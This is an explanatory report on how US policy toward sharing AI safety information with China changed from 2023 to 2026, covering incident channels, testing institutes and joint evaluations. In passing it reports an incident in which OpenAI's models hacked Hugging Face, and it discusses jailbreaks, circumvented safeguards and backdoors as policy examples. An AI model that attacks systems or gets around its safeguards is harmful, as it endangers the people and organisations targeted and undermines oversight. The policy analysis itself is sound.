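# How United States policy on sharing AI safety information with rivals shifted, 2023 to 2025

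## What safety information is and the case for and against sharing it with a rival

AI safety information is knowledge that helps prevent or limit harm from artificial intelligence. It includes notices that something has gone wrong, methods for testing AI models, the results of those tests and descriptions of safeguards. AI companies, universities and government institutes produce it, and much of it appears in open research papers. The rest stays private for commercial or security reasons, and governments have to decide which other governments may see it. The difficult case for the United States is China, its main competitor in AI and the country whose laboratories build the systems most like American ones.

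US policy on this question changed direction twice between 2023 and 2026. The Biden administration held limited talks with China, including one meeting devoted to AI, in Geneva in May 2024. In 2025 the Trump administration put competition first, most openly in its AI Action Plan that July. Talks resumed in 2026, and the round planned for September was the first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump (Washington Examiner, 2026, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). By the end of that month, both governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The rivalry continued despite the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who proposed incident notices to Chinese officials on September 20, had warned less than two weeks earlier that "nothing else would matter" if China won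 the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

### Four things a government can share

People can disagree about "sharing safety information" simply because they have different things in mind. A government can share at least these:

- **Notice of an incident:** a message that an AI system has caused serious harm, or nearly did.
- **Testing methods:** the procedures for an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do, how safely it behaves or how easily people can misuse it.
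- **Test results:** what an evaluation found about particular models.
- **Pledges about use:** promises about what a government will or won't do with AI.

Pledges are on the list because the two governments exchange them, although they convey intentions rather than technical knowledge. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier that month, Bessent had said he also expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, but he did not mention exchanging test results, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

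Suppose a laboratory in California finds a new jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model complies with something it should refuse. This one gets a model to write working attack code. The laboratory tries it on other companies' American and Chinese models, and it works on most of them. The laboratory then informs the US government, and officials have to decide what to tell Beijing.

They could send a notice saying only that a jailbreak works across many models, that criminals may already have it, and what sort of attack to watch for. The notice would leave out the jailbreak's wording, though knowing that it exists would help Chinese researchers a little, because people search harder for what they know is there. Chinese laboratories could check their logs for signs of misuse. If somebody used a jailbroken American model to attack a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing would have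 a reason to consider criminals before they blamed the US government.

Sharing the testing method would do more good and more harm. The method might be a program that generates thousands of rewordings of a harmful request and measures how often they get past a model's safeguards. Chinese laboratories could run it before releasing a model and fix this vulnerability and others like it. Testing before release is especially important for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because a developer can't fix copies that other people already have. But the program would work just as well for finding jailbreaks in American models.

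The test results would be a list of which models failed, how often and on what subjects. A developer could use its own entry to repair its model, but an attacker could use the whole list to pick targets and to learn what the American models can do once their safeguards are off. Results that arrive after the American companies have fixed their models are far less useful to an attacker, and US officials could also limit the risk by sending each Chinese developer only the results for its own model.

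Finally, the two governments could promise not to use the jailbreak against each other. This would reveal no technical knowledge, but it would prevent little by itself, since investigators often couldn't tell whether a hacker with a jailbroken model worked for a state or for himself.

### The case for sharing

The simplest argument for sharing is that AI accidents cross borders. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), whose signatories included China and the United States, called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) said that an AI catastrophe on the scale some critics fear would devastate both countries, and that terrorists using AI could strike either. They disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is. The argument also applies to less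 extreme risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of money laundering through cryptocurrency, which no country can manage alone and which the United States and China agreed to fight together.

Warnings can also keep one government from misreading the other. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on September 30, 1971, is a fairly exact precedent. Each side agreed to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon also had to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. Each side also had to notify the other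 when missile warning systems detected unidentified objects, or when there were signs of interference with those systems, if this could create a risk of war. Urgent messages would go mainly over the hot line between Washington and Moscow. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side promised to act in a way that made misinterpretation less likely, and could inform the other or ask for information.

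The agreement didn't require either side to explain how its weapons or warning systems worked. It is good evidence that bitter rivals can accept a duty to warn, though its text can't show how well the duty worked in practice.

The analogy with AI is weak in places. A possible nuclear detonation is a fairly clear trigger for a report, and the two governments owned the weapons. The negotiators of 1971 settled most of what had to be reported, and to whom, in two short articles. AI incidents mostly begin inside companies, which may be slow to tell even their own government, and Washington and Beijing have published no shared threshold for what counts as an incident. Bucknall and colleagues write that any protocol for reporting AI incidents would have to specify which types and sizes of incident require a report, and who receives what information.

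There is also a precedent for sharing a safeguard with a rival. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets. A jailbreak test is much harder to explain without revealing the jailbreak itself.

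Talks are also a way to learn about a rival. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July 2026 that dialogue is how Americans get "visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her argument would hold even if the American side shared nothing. Bessent used similar language about his own proposal, telling reporters that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system*).

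### The case against sharing

Chu then asked how, without talks, the United States could understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. Chinese officials can reason the same way about American vulnerabilities. Anyone who shares a description of a flaw has to assume that the recipient will consider exploiting it, and in the jailbreak case the flaw would be in products that millions of people use.

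Less obviously, testing methods can make a rival's models better. To find out how much harm a model could do, an evaluator has to get the best possible performance out of it, and the techniques for doing this, known as elicitation, work for any purpose. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which produced much better results on many tasks. The instruction is valuable in evaluations, and some developers now build it into the standing instructions of their reasoning models. A numerical test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants to build that ability a score to aim at.

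The same paper sets out four risks of technical cooperation. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, or help the rival in particular. It could expose other sensitive information. For example, a joint study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. Cooperation could also let a partner with bad intentions do harm, such as by planting a backdoor in shared software. The paper rates four areas of work against these risks.

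| Area of work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (agreed procedures and best practices) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared computing and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
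| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Standards for incident reports fall under protocols, the safest row in the table. The methods and results from the jailbreak case fall under evaluations, whose sensitivity depends largely on what is being tested. Tests for false or biased content reveal little that is sensitive, while tests for cyberattack skills or help with biological weapons can reveal a lot. Pledges don't appear in the table, but a rival needs some way to check a pledge before relying on it, and verification research aims to provide one.

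Bucknall and colleagues based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement. The highest risk rating is "moderate", and they say explicitly that governments need not avoid the riskier areas. But the paper dates from April 2025. A year later Anthropic released its Mythos model, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks raised high-level concern in both countries, as Chow noted. A method for testing how well a model can hack is probably more sensitive now than when it was rated. None of this gives much reason to withhold a bare incident notice.

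The last objection is that Chinese negotiators could use safety talks to press for relief from export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and related technology to China. This worry has some basis. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, noted that the two countries' trade negotiators now mainly coordinate AI issues, and they expected the renewed dialogue to deal with export controls and model governance. American officials have so far tried to keep the subjects apart. At the September 2026 talks, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion, although Beijing has wanted to reopen them more consistently than anything else (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that the US introduced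 new curbs on AI chips in November, while the talks were still going on.

### Where things stood in 2023

Cooperation and restriction were already happening at the same time in the autumn of 2023. On November 1 and 2, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China attended and joined the declaration, along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories wrote of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them. The declaration includes evaluation metrics and safety-testing tools among the policies that each country would build for itself, but no signatory promised to share test results or warn others of accidents. The United States used the occasion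 to announce its own AI Safety Institute, as Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023) reported.

About two weeks before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, which it had introduced in October 2022 to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, out of China. The American chip designer Nvidia had responded to the original controls by making versions for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips, which stayed under the limits. The October 2023 update covered those versions too. Bucknall and colleagues describe the controls as explicitly designed to protect an American advantage in AI, and say they have affected cooperation between the two governments.

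American and Chinese academics had much closer ties on AI safety than their governments did. Biden and Xi first had AI on a summit agenda in 2023, whereas China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most frequent source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers. It has kept that place since, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. So a good deal of safety knowledge was already crossing the Pacific in published form.

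## Direct talks with China, from Geneva in 2024 to the incident channel of 2026

### Woodside and Geneva

The US and Chinese governments started talking about AI safety long after their researchers did. On November 15, 2023, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI and how to make it safer. They did not specify what the talks should produce. The two delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024.

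Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Commerce Department officials also attended. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

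Beijing seems to have seen the talks as one part of a steadier relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington saw them as specialised risk management, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls Geneva a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. This oversimplifies, since Chhabra and Center were policy officials and China had also sent officials from its science and industry ministries. Brookings also describes the meeting as focused on military uses of AI, but the White House's list of participants includes no defence ministry on either side.

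The two governments issued no joint statement. Each published its own summary of the meeting, or readout, and the two had little in common. Both reported an exchange of views on the benefits and risks of AI. The Americans added that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese added that they had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry, and they argued that the United Nations should be the main place to govern AI.

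The two governments almost certainly shared no technical information at the meeting. Beforehand, American officials told reporters that it wouldn't involve technical collaboration or joint research on the most advanced models, and that controls on technology weren't negotiable. Afterwards, neither government mentioned testing methods, test results or a way to report incidents. Each side probably learned little more than what worried the other and how the other described its approach to risk.

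In August 2024, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed plans for a second round with the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Beijing. It didn't happen under Biden, and neither government said much about why. The most plausible reason is that the two sides had little left to discuss after Geneva, because China wanted relief from American restrictions and the Americans had ruled out both that and technical exchange. There was also hardly any time after the November election.

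David Edelman takes part in unofficial talks on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua University. He said in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the two governments don't trust each other on these issues, and that the political relationship gets in the way of even academic exchanges. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the outcomes of the official talks "modest".

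### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi made their most specific commitment in Lima on November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two countries had never made this commitment to each other before, and both governments published it. Biden and Xi also said that military AI required careful thought about its risks and "prudent and responsible" development.

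Sullivan told reporters that nobody was about to hand nuclear decisions to a computer. He presented the statement as a first step in managing a long-term risk on which the two nuclear powers had not yet reached any agreement. His case was reasonable, since China had suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July.

But the commitment is narrow. The leaders didn't define "human control" or create a way to verify it, and they left out everything that comes before the decision. Suppose an AI system analyzes radar and satellite data and indicates that forty missiles are incoming, and a second system ranks possible responses for the commanders who advise the president. The president has a few minutes to choose. Because a human makes the decision, the country has kept its commitment, even if the warning was false and nobody had time to question it.

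American policy was already broader than the Lima statement. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement does not cover informing that decision. The United States therefore took on no new commitment, but Xi endorsed a principle that China had not accepted in a bilateral statement before.

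The leaders also pointed to their support for each other's resolutions at the UN General Assembly. China had co-sponsored an American resolution of March 2024 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the United States had co-sponsored a Chinese one of July 2024 on helping other countries, especially poorer ones, build AI capabilities. Neither resolution is binding, and both cover only non-military AI. More than a hundred countries backed each of them, so co-sponsoring was politically easy for Washington and Beijing.

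### No official talks in 2025

The Trump administration seems to have let the dialogue lapse rather than cancelling it. One person who urged Trump's transition team to continue it recalled, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the new administration was "far more laissez-faire" and "didn't seem particularly interested". A trade war then dominated the relationship for much of 2025, and the AI Action Plan treated China as a competitor. Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce when they met in South Korea that October, but didn't restart the AI talks.

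The gap lasted more than two years. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found this remarkable given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents the most advanced systems were causing (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). The unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua continued, but their participants couldn't commit either government to anything.

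### How the talks came back

Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model changed the administration's mind, or at least gave it a reason to act. Officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI.

Outside experts kept their expectations low. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought the first meeting might settle some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier (most advanced) model (Washington Examiner). Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start, according to ThePrint. In the same report, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said that Chinese officials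 also worried about the other side's safeguards, doubting whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

A Tsinghua scholar quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggested narrower work: technical exchanges on evaluation, exercises in which officials rehearse an AI crisis, shared terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. The misunderstanding she worried about most was that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

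The Treasury led the American side this time, rather than the National Security Council and the State Department. In New York in September, Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The earlier Geneva talks had taken place outside that mechanism.

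AI had thus moved from its own meeting into a negotiation about tariffs and investment. This gave the subject more powerful sponsors than it had in Geneva, but it also meant that incident warnings were discussed alongside issues the two countries bargain over.

Trump's public position was hard to reconcile with Bessent's proposal. On September 24, the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that both he and China wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Hours later, standing next to Trump, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In their talks, Xi urged the two countries to draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", according to the Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping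 Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). He was probably referring to chips as well as safety.

### Two versions of the September agreement

At the end of the visit, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which match almost word for word. According to both, the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a direct channel for incidents.

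The two governments used different names for the talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's new term for AI in general, though researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese government nevertheless wrote "AI" throughout its announcement, as did the state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

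The two versions also give slightly different dates for the next exchange, "by November 2026" in the American one and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Wang Yi later added that the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026)). The White House's passage on the dialogue contains no such promise.

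Both accounts devote only one sentence to the incident channel. According to Wu, the governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries.

### What would count as an incident, and who would answer

On September 26, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what the governments would tell each other. Nearly two months later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

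The threshold matters in cases like the one in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. If the channel is only for threats to national security, as Bessent first proposed, American officials could have decided that an attack on one company didn't qualify and that they didn't have to warn Beijing. If it covers any serious incident, they would have found it harder to stay silent, because a model that can break into one platform can probably break into others, including Chinese ones. As long as each government applies its own threshold, a government with an embarrassing incident to report also decides whether that incident was serious.

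Staffing is an equally practical problem. An alert about a runaway hacking agent is useful only if the person who receives it can, within hours, reach engineers who know what to look for. Trade negotiators don't normally do that work. The governments could route alerts through their cybersecurity agencies instead, but some of those agencies also spy on the other country.

Officials have answered only part of this. Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, which suggests who should report first. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed a different objection, that talks with China might lead to international control of AI. He wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. He presumably meant to reassure Americans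 who dislike the talks, but the statement doesn't clarify when the channel would be used.

### The November promises

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent went beyond incident alerts, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times). Of everything on the 2026 agenda, the exchange on testing comes closest to giving China technical safety knowledge, which the Biden administration had ruled out before Geneva. How close depends on whether "best practices" means a list of subjects to test for or working elicitation methods, which Bessent didn't specify. He warned in the same speech that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

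Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, while their governments were still at odds over AI chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

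Bessent announced the understanding on military AI the next day, in a television interview reported by AsiaOne. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and that it shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". Later he said that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. A rule about launching major operations is much narrower than one about any military decision, because it would allow a drone to pick its own target as long as a person had ordered the operation it was part of.

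The Chinese readout doesn't settle which version is right, because it doesn't mention military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI should always remain under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's account but much more general. Both governments published the narrow Lima commitment in matching words, whereas the public evidence for the Shenzhen commitment, which would cover far more weapons, is mainly one side's description. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen commitment would work.

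It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but neither his reported remarks afterwards nor the Chinese readout mentioned a round. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced one, or to have said that the incident channel was open or had been used. The officials may have met quietly, but both governments had publicised the Geneva meeting, and China had announced the September talks within days, so the silence is some evidence that the November round did not happen on schedule. It would be harder to tell from outside whether the channel was working, since governments might well keep individual alerts secret.

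Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will also have to decide what to do about their trade truce. The truce expires on January 10, 2027.

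## The AI Safety Institute and its international network, before and after the renaming

While American diplomats dealt with Beijing, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was building ties with friendlier governments. AISI was a small office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and measurement methods. The Biden administration announced AISI at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and it began work in early 2024.

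AISI researched AI safety, tested advanced models, and issued guidance for the people who build and use them. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the typical budget of such institutes at around $10 million a year. AISI had no power to regulate companies or make them hand over their models.

### How AISI got access to models

AISI couldn't compel companies to cooperate, so it relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 it announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, as MeriTalk reported. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, said that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on tests. The companies had reasons to agree, since a good result from a government tester could reassure customers. That October, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the firms that asked Congress to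 give the institute a basis in law. In June 2026 a House committee was still advancing a bill to do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

In November 2024, AISI and its British counterpart published early findings from a joint pre-release test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test covered the model's biological, cyber and software abilities, and its safeguards. TIME reported that both institutes found people could "routinely" get around the safeguards. Readers in China could see this last finding too, but it revealed little because earlier research had found the same weakness in other models.

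### From Seoul to San Francisco

AISI first worked with other governments one at a time. In April 2024 the United States signed an agreement with Britain on cooperation between their institutes and opened a dialogue with the European Union's AI Office. In May, at a summit in Seoul, a group of mostly allied governments signed a statement of intent on AI safety science. The statement was vague about what they would do, adding only that cooperation "may include" coordinating research, sharing information and developing evaluations together. At the same summit Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, announced a network of institutes to carry out this cooperation.

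The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco on November 20 and 21, 2024, with AISI as chair. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network's mission statement, which Canada's innovation department (ISED) published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), names four areas of work: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members planned to share research findings and the results of their own evaluations. But the statement qualifies each area with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member had a duty to share anything, even with its allies.

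The Network's first funding announcement was for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio or video. Governments and philanthropies committed more than $11 million to study problems such as fraud, impersonation and sexual images of children. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* breaks down the sum. The United States offered $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, USAID, partly for wider work on responsible AI in poorer countries. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years, Australia about $1.4 million a year, and the Knight Foundation $3 million. Two smaller donors committed the rest. The total includes only one year of the Korean and Australian money. The American share was probably the least secure, since the Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025.

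### The first joint test

Before the meeting, American, British and Singaporean experts led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. They tested its general academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and its tendency toward "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which a model makes things up when it is supposed to use only the material it has been given. The aim was more to find out whether institutes in different countries could run comparable tests than whether Llama was dangerous.

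They found that small differences in method, and in how testers optimised the model, could change the results. If one institute lets a model work through a problem before answering and another asks only for the answer, the two may report different scores for the same model. A government that receives both scores without the methods can't tell which to believe. Sharing useful test results therefore usually requires a government to share some of its method as well, which is more sensitive information to give a rival.

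However, nothing in this first test was sensitive. Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model, so a Chinese laboratory could have downloaded it and run similar tests.

### Why China was outside

Neither the mission statement nor the American fact sheet mentions China. The procedural reasons for leaving China out were that it hadn't signed the Seoul statement and had no official national AI safety institute. But Kenya was included, though it hadn't signed either and, according to CSIS, hadn't clearly said whether it would set up an institute. Politics is the better explanation. Six months earlier in Geneva, American officials had complained about China's misuse of AI, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said in a recorded message to the San Francisco meeting that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road".

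How much China missed by being outside the network depended on what members shared. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) sorted the information that members might exchange. They saw very little risk in sharing how a country had set up its institute, which models it thought worth testing, its testing software, or its definition of an AI incident. Institutes might prefer to withhold techniques for eliciting a model's best performance and details of its design.

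It was harder to decide whether to share test results. Sharing them would avoid duplicated work and help institutes without access to the models. But companies might stop volunteering their models if they knew ten governments would see the results, and results about cyberattacks could affect national security. Adan and colleagues advised against pooling companies' confidential information or early access to models across the Network. They also suggested that methods for testing national security risks might be shared only among institutes whose governments already shared intelligence. Under that rule, some Network members would not have received the most sensitive material. China mainly lost the chance to take part in joint tests, see unpublished drafts, and argue about what makes a good evaluation before the others had decided.

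The case for admitting China to the network is that it builds some of the most advanced models, so common testing standards are less useful if Chinese developers don't use them. CSIS suggested requiring new members to show they could contribute expertise, which China would have done more easily than some of the founding members.

On the other hand, existing members might have shared less if a rival had joined. The Network was poorly equipped to manage that problem because it was new and had no formal way of deciding who could join or what members could see.

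Adan and colleagues proposed ways to give China partial access. The Chinese government could become an associate member, joining working groups on shared interests without a vote, or the Network could admit particular institutions as observers. One candidate was the Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed laboratory that had built a widely used evaluation platform and tests covering biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Two others were a policy institute at Tsinghua University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which also evaluated models but was part of a government ministry. The Network could have tried them out on short projects, so that any cooperation that went badly would end with the project. Raimondo had hinted before the San Francisco meeting that she might invite Chinese scientists.

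The United States would have given up almost nothing through an observer arrangement for work like the Llama test, and American evaluators might have learned something from the Shanghai AI Lab's tests. Such an arrangement would have been much harder to defend for tests of hacking ability.

### Paris and the new name

Trump took office two months after the launch. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration, which China signed. The declaration was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, so the US refusal is weak evidence about whether Washington would keep exchanging test methods with its allies.

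The institute's own absence is better evidence. The Biden administration had planned the Network's early work around the Paris summit, yet AISI had no part in the summit, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The Network also completed a second joint test that month, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine participants, every member except the United States. The new administration may not be the only reason the United States was missing from the test, because the exercise was dated only three weeks after the inauguration and must have taken some time.

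In late May 2025, Axios reported that the administration planned to call the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would instead become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the word "safety" appears only in the institute's old name. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", though the institute had never had the power to regulate.

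The table compares what AISI did or planned with the tasks in Lutnick's statement.

| Task | AISI, to June 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Voluntary agreements with AI companies | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary guidelines and standards | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating adversaries' AI systems, including for backdoors | Not a stated task | Yes |
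| Tracking foreign AI adoption and international competition | Not a stated task | Yes |
| Resisting foreign regulation of American technology | Only indirectly | Yes |
| Reducing risks from synthetic content | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Safety research and testing with other countries' institutes | Yes, as chair of the Network | Not mentioned |

The staff may have kept doing tasks that the one-page statement left out, and CAISI did stay in the Network. The added tasks also had some precedent at the old institute. On the day the Network met, AISI announced a task force with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others to test models for national security risks, partly to stop adversaries from misusing American technology. The Biden administration had also hoped that the Network would prevent a "patchwork" of rules that could hamper innovation. CSIS recommended that the United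 States lead the Network, partly because doing so would give Washington a say in how the European Union regulated American companies.

### A change of name or of purpose?

Close observers of the institute disagreed about how much had changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had lobbied for AISI, welcomed the announcement. Its president, Brad Carson, thought the focus on evaluating models and finding security flaws showed that the administration took security seriously alongside innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reported that guidance, testing and evaluation would continue, though with a lighter approach to regulation. Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name in February 2025.

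Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw the renaming as a shift from a vision of AI governance that emphasised long-term risks and public accountability to a competing one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness first.

Later events support Carson on domestic testing. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's priorities but kept them, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under the new agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testing those versions helps CAISI find out what a model could do after a successful jailbreak. On paper, the government had access to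 more companies' models than it had under Biden.

Carvao's reading fits better on sharing with other countries. Lutnick's statement doesn't task CAISI with passing safety information to any foreign government. Its foreign work is to assess rivals and defend American companies. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, including tracking strategic competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. Adan and colleagues had suggested Chinese laboratories as observers, but CAISI was now supposed to inspect Chinese models for hidden dangers. China lost little in practice, because the Biden administration hadn't let it into the network, while the allies had more to lose.

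### The Network drops "safety" too

The Network carried on with less American involvement. In July 2025, when members met in Vancouver, it published a third joint test, which covered AI agents that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The list of participants published by Britain's institute, UK AISI, again includes every member except the United States. The United States had helped lead the first test but was missing from the next two, as the tests moved on to more dangerous abilities.

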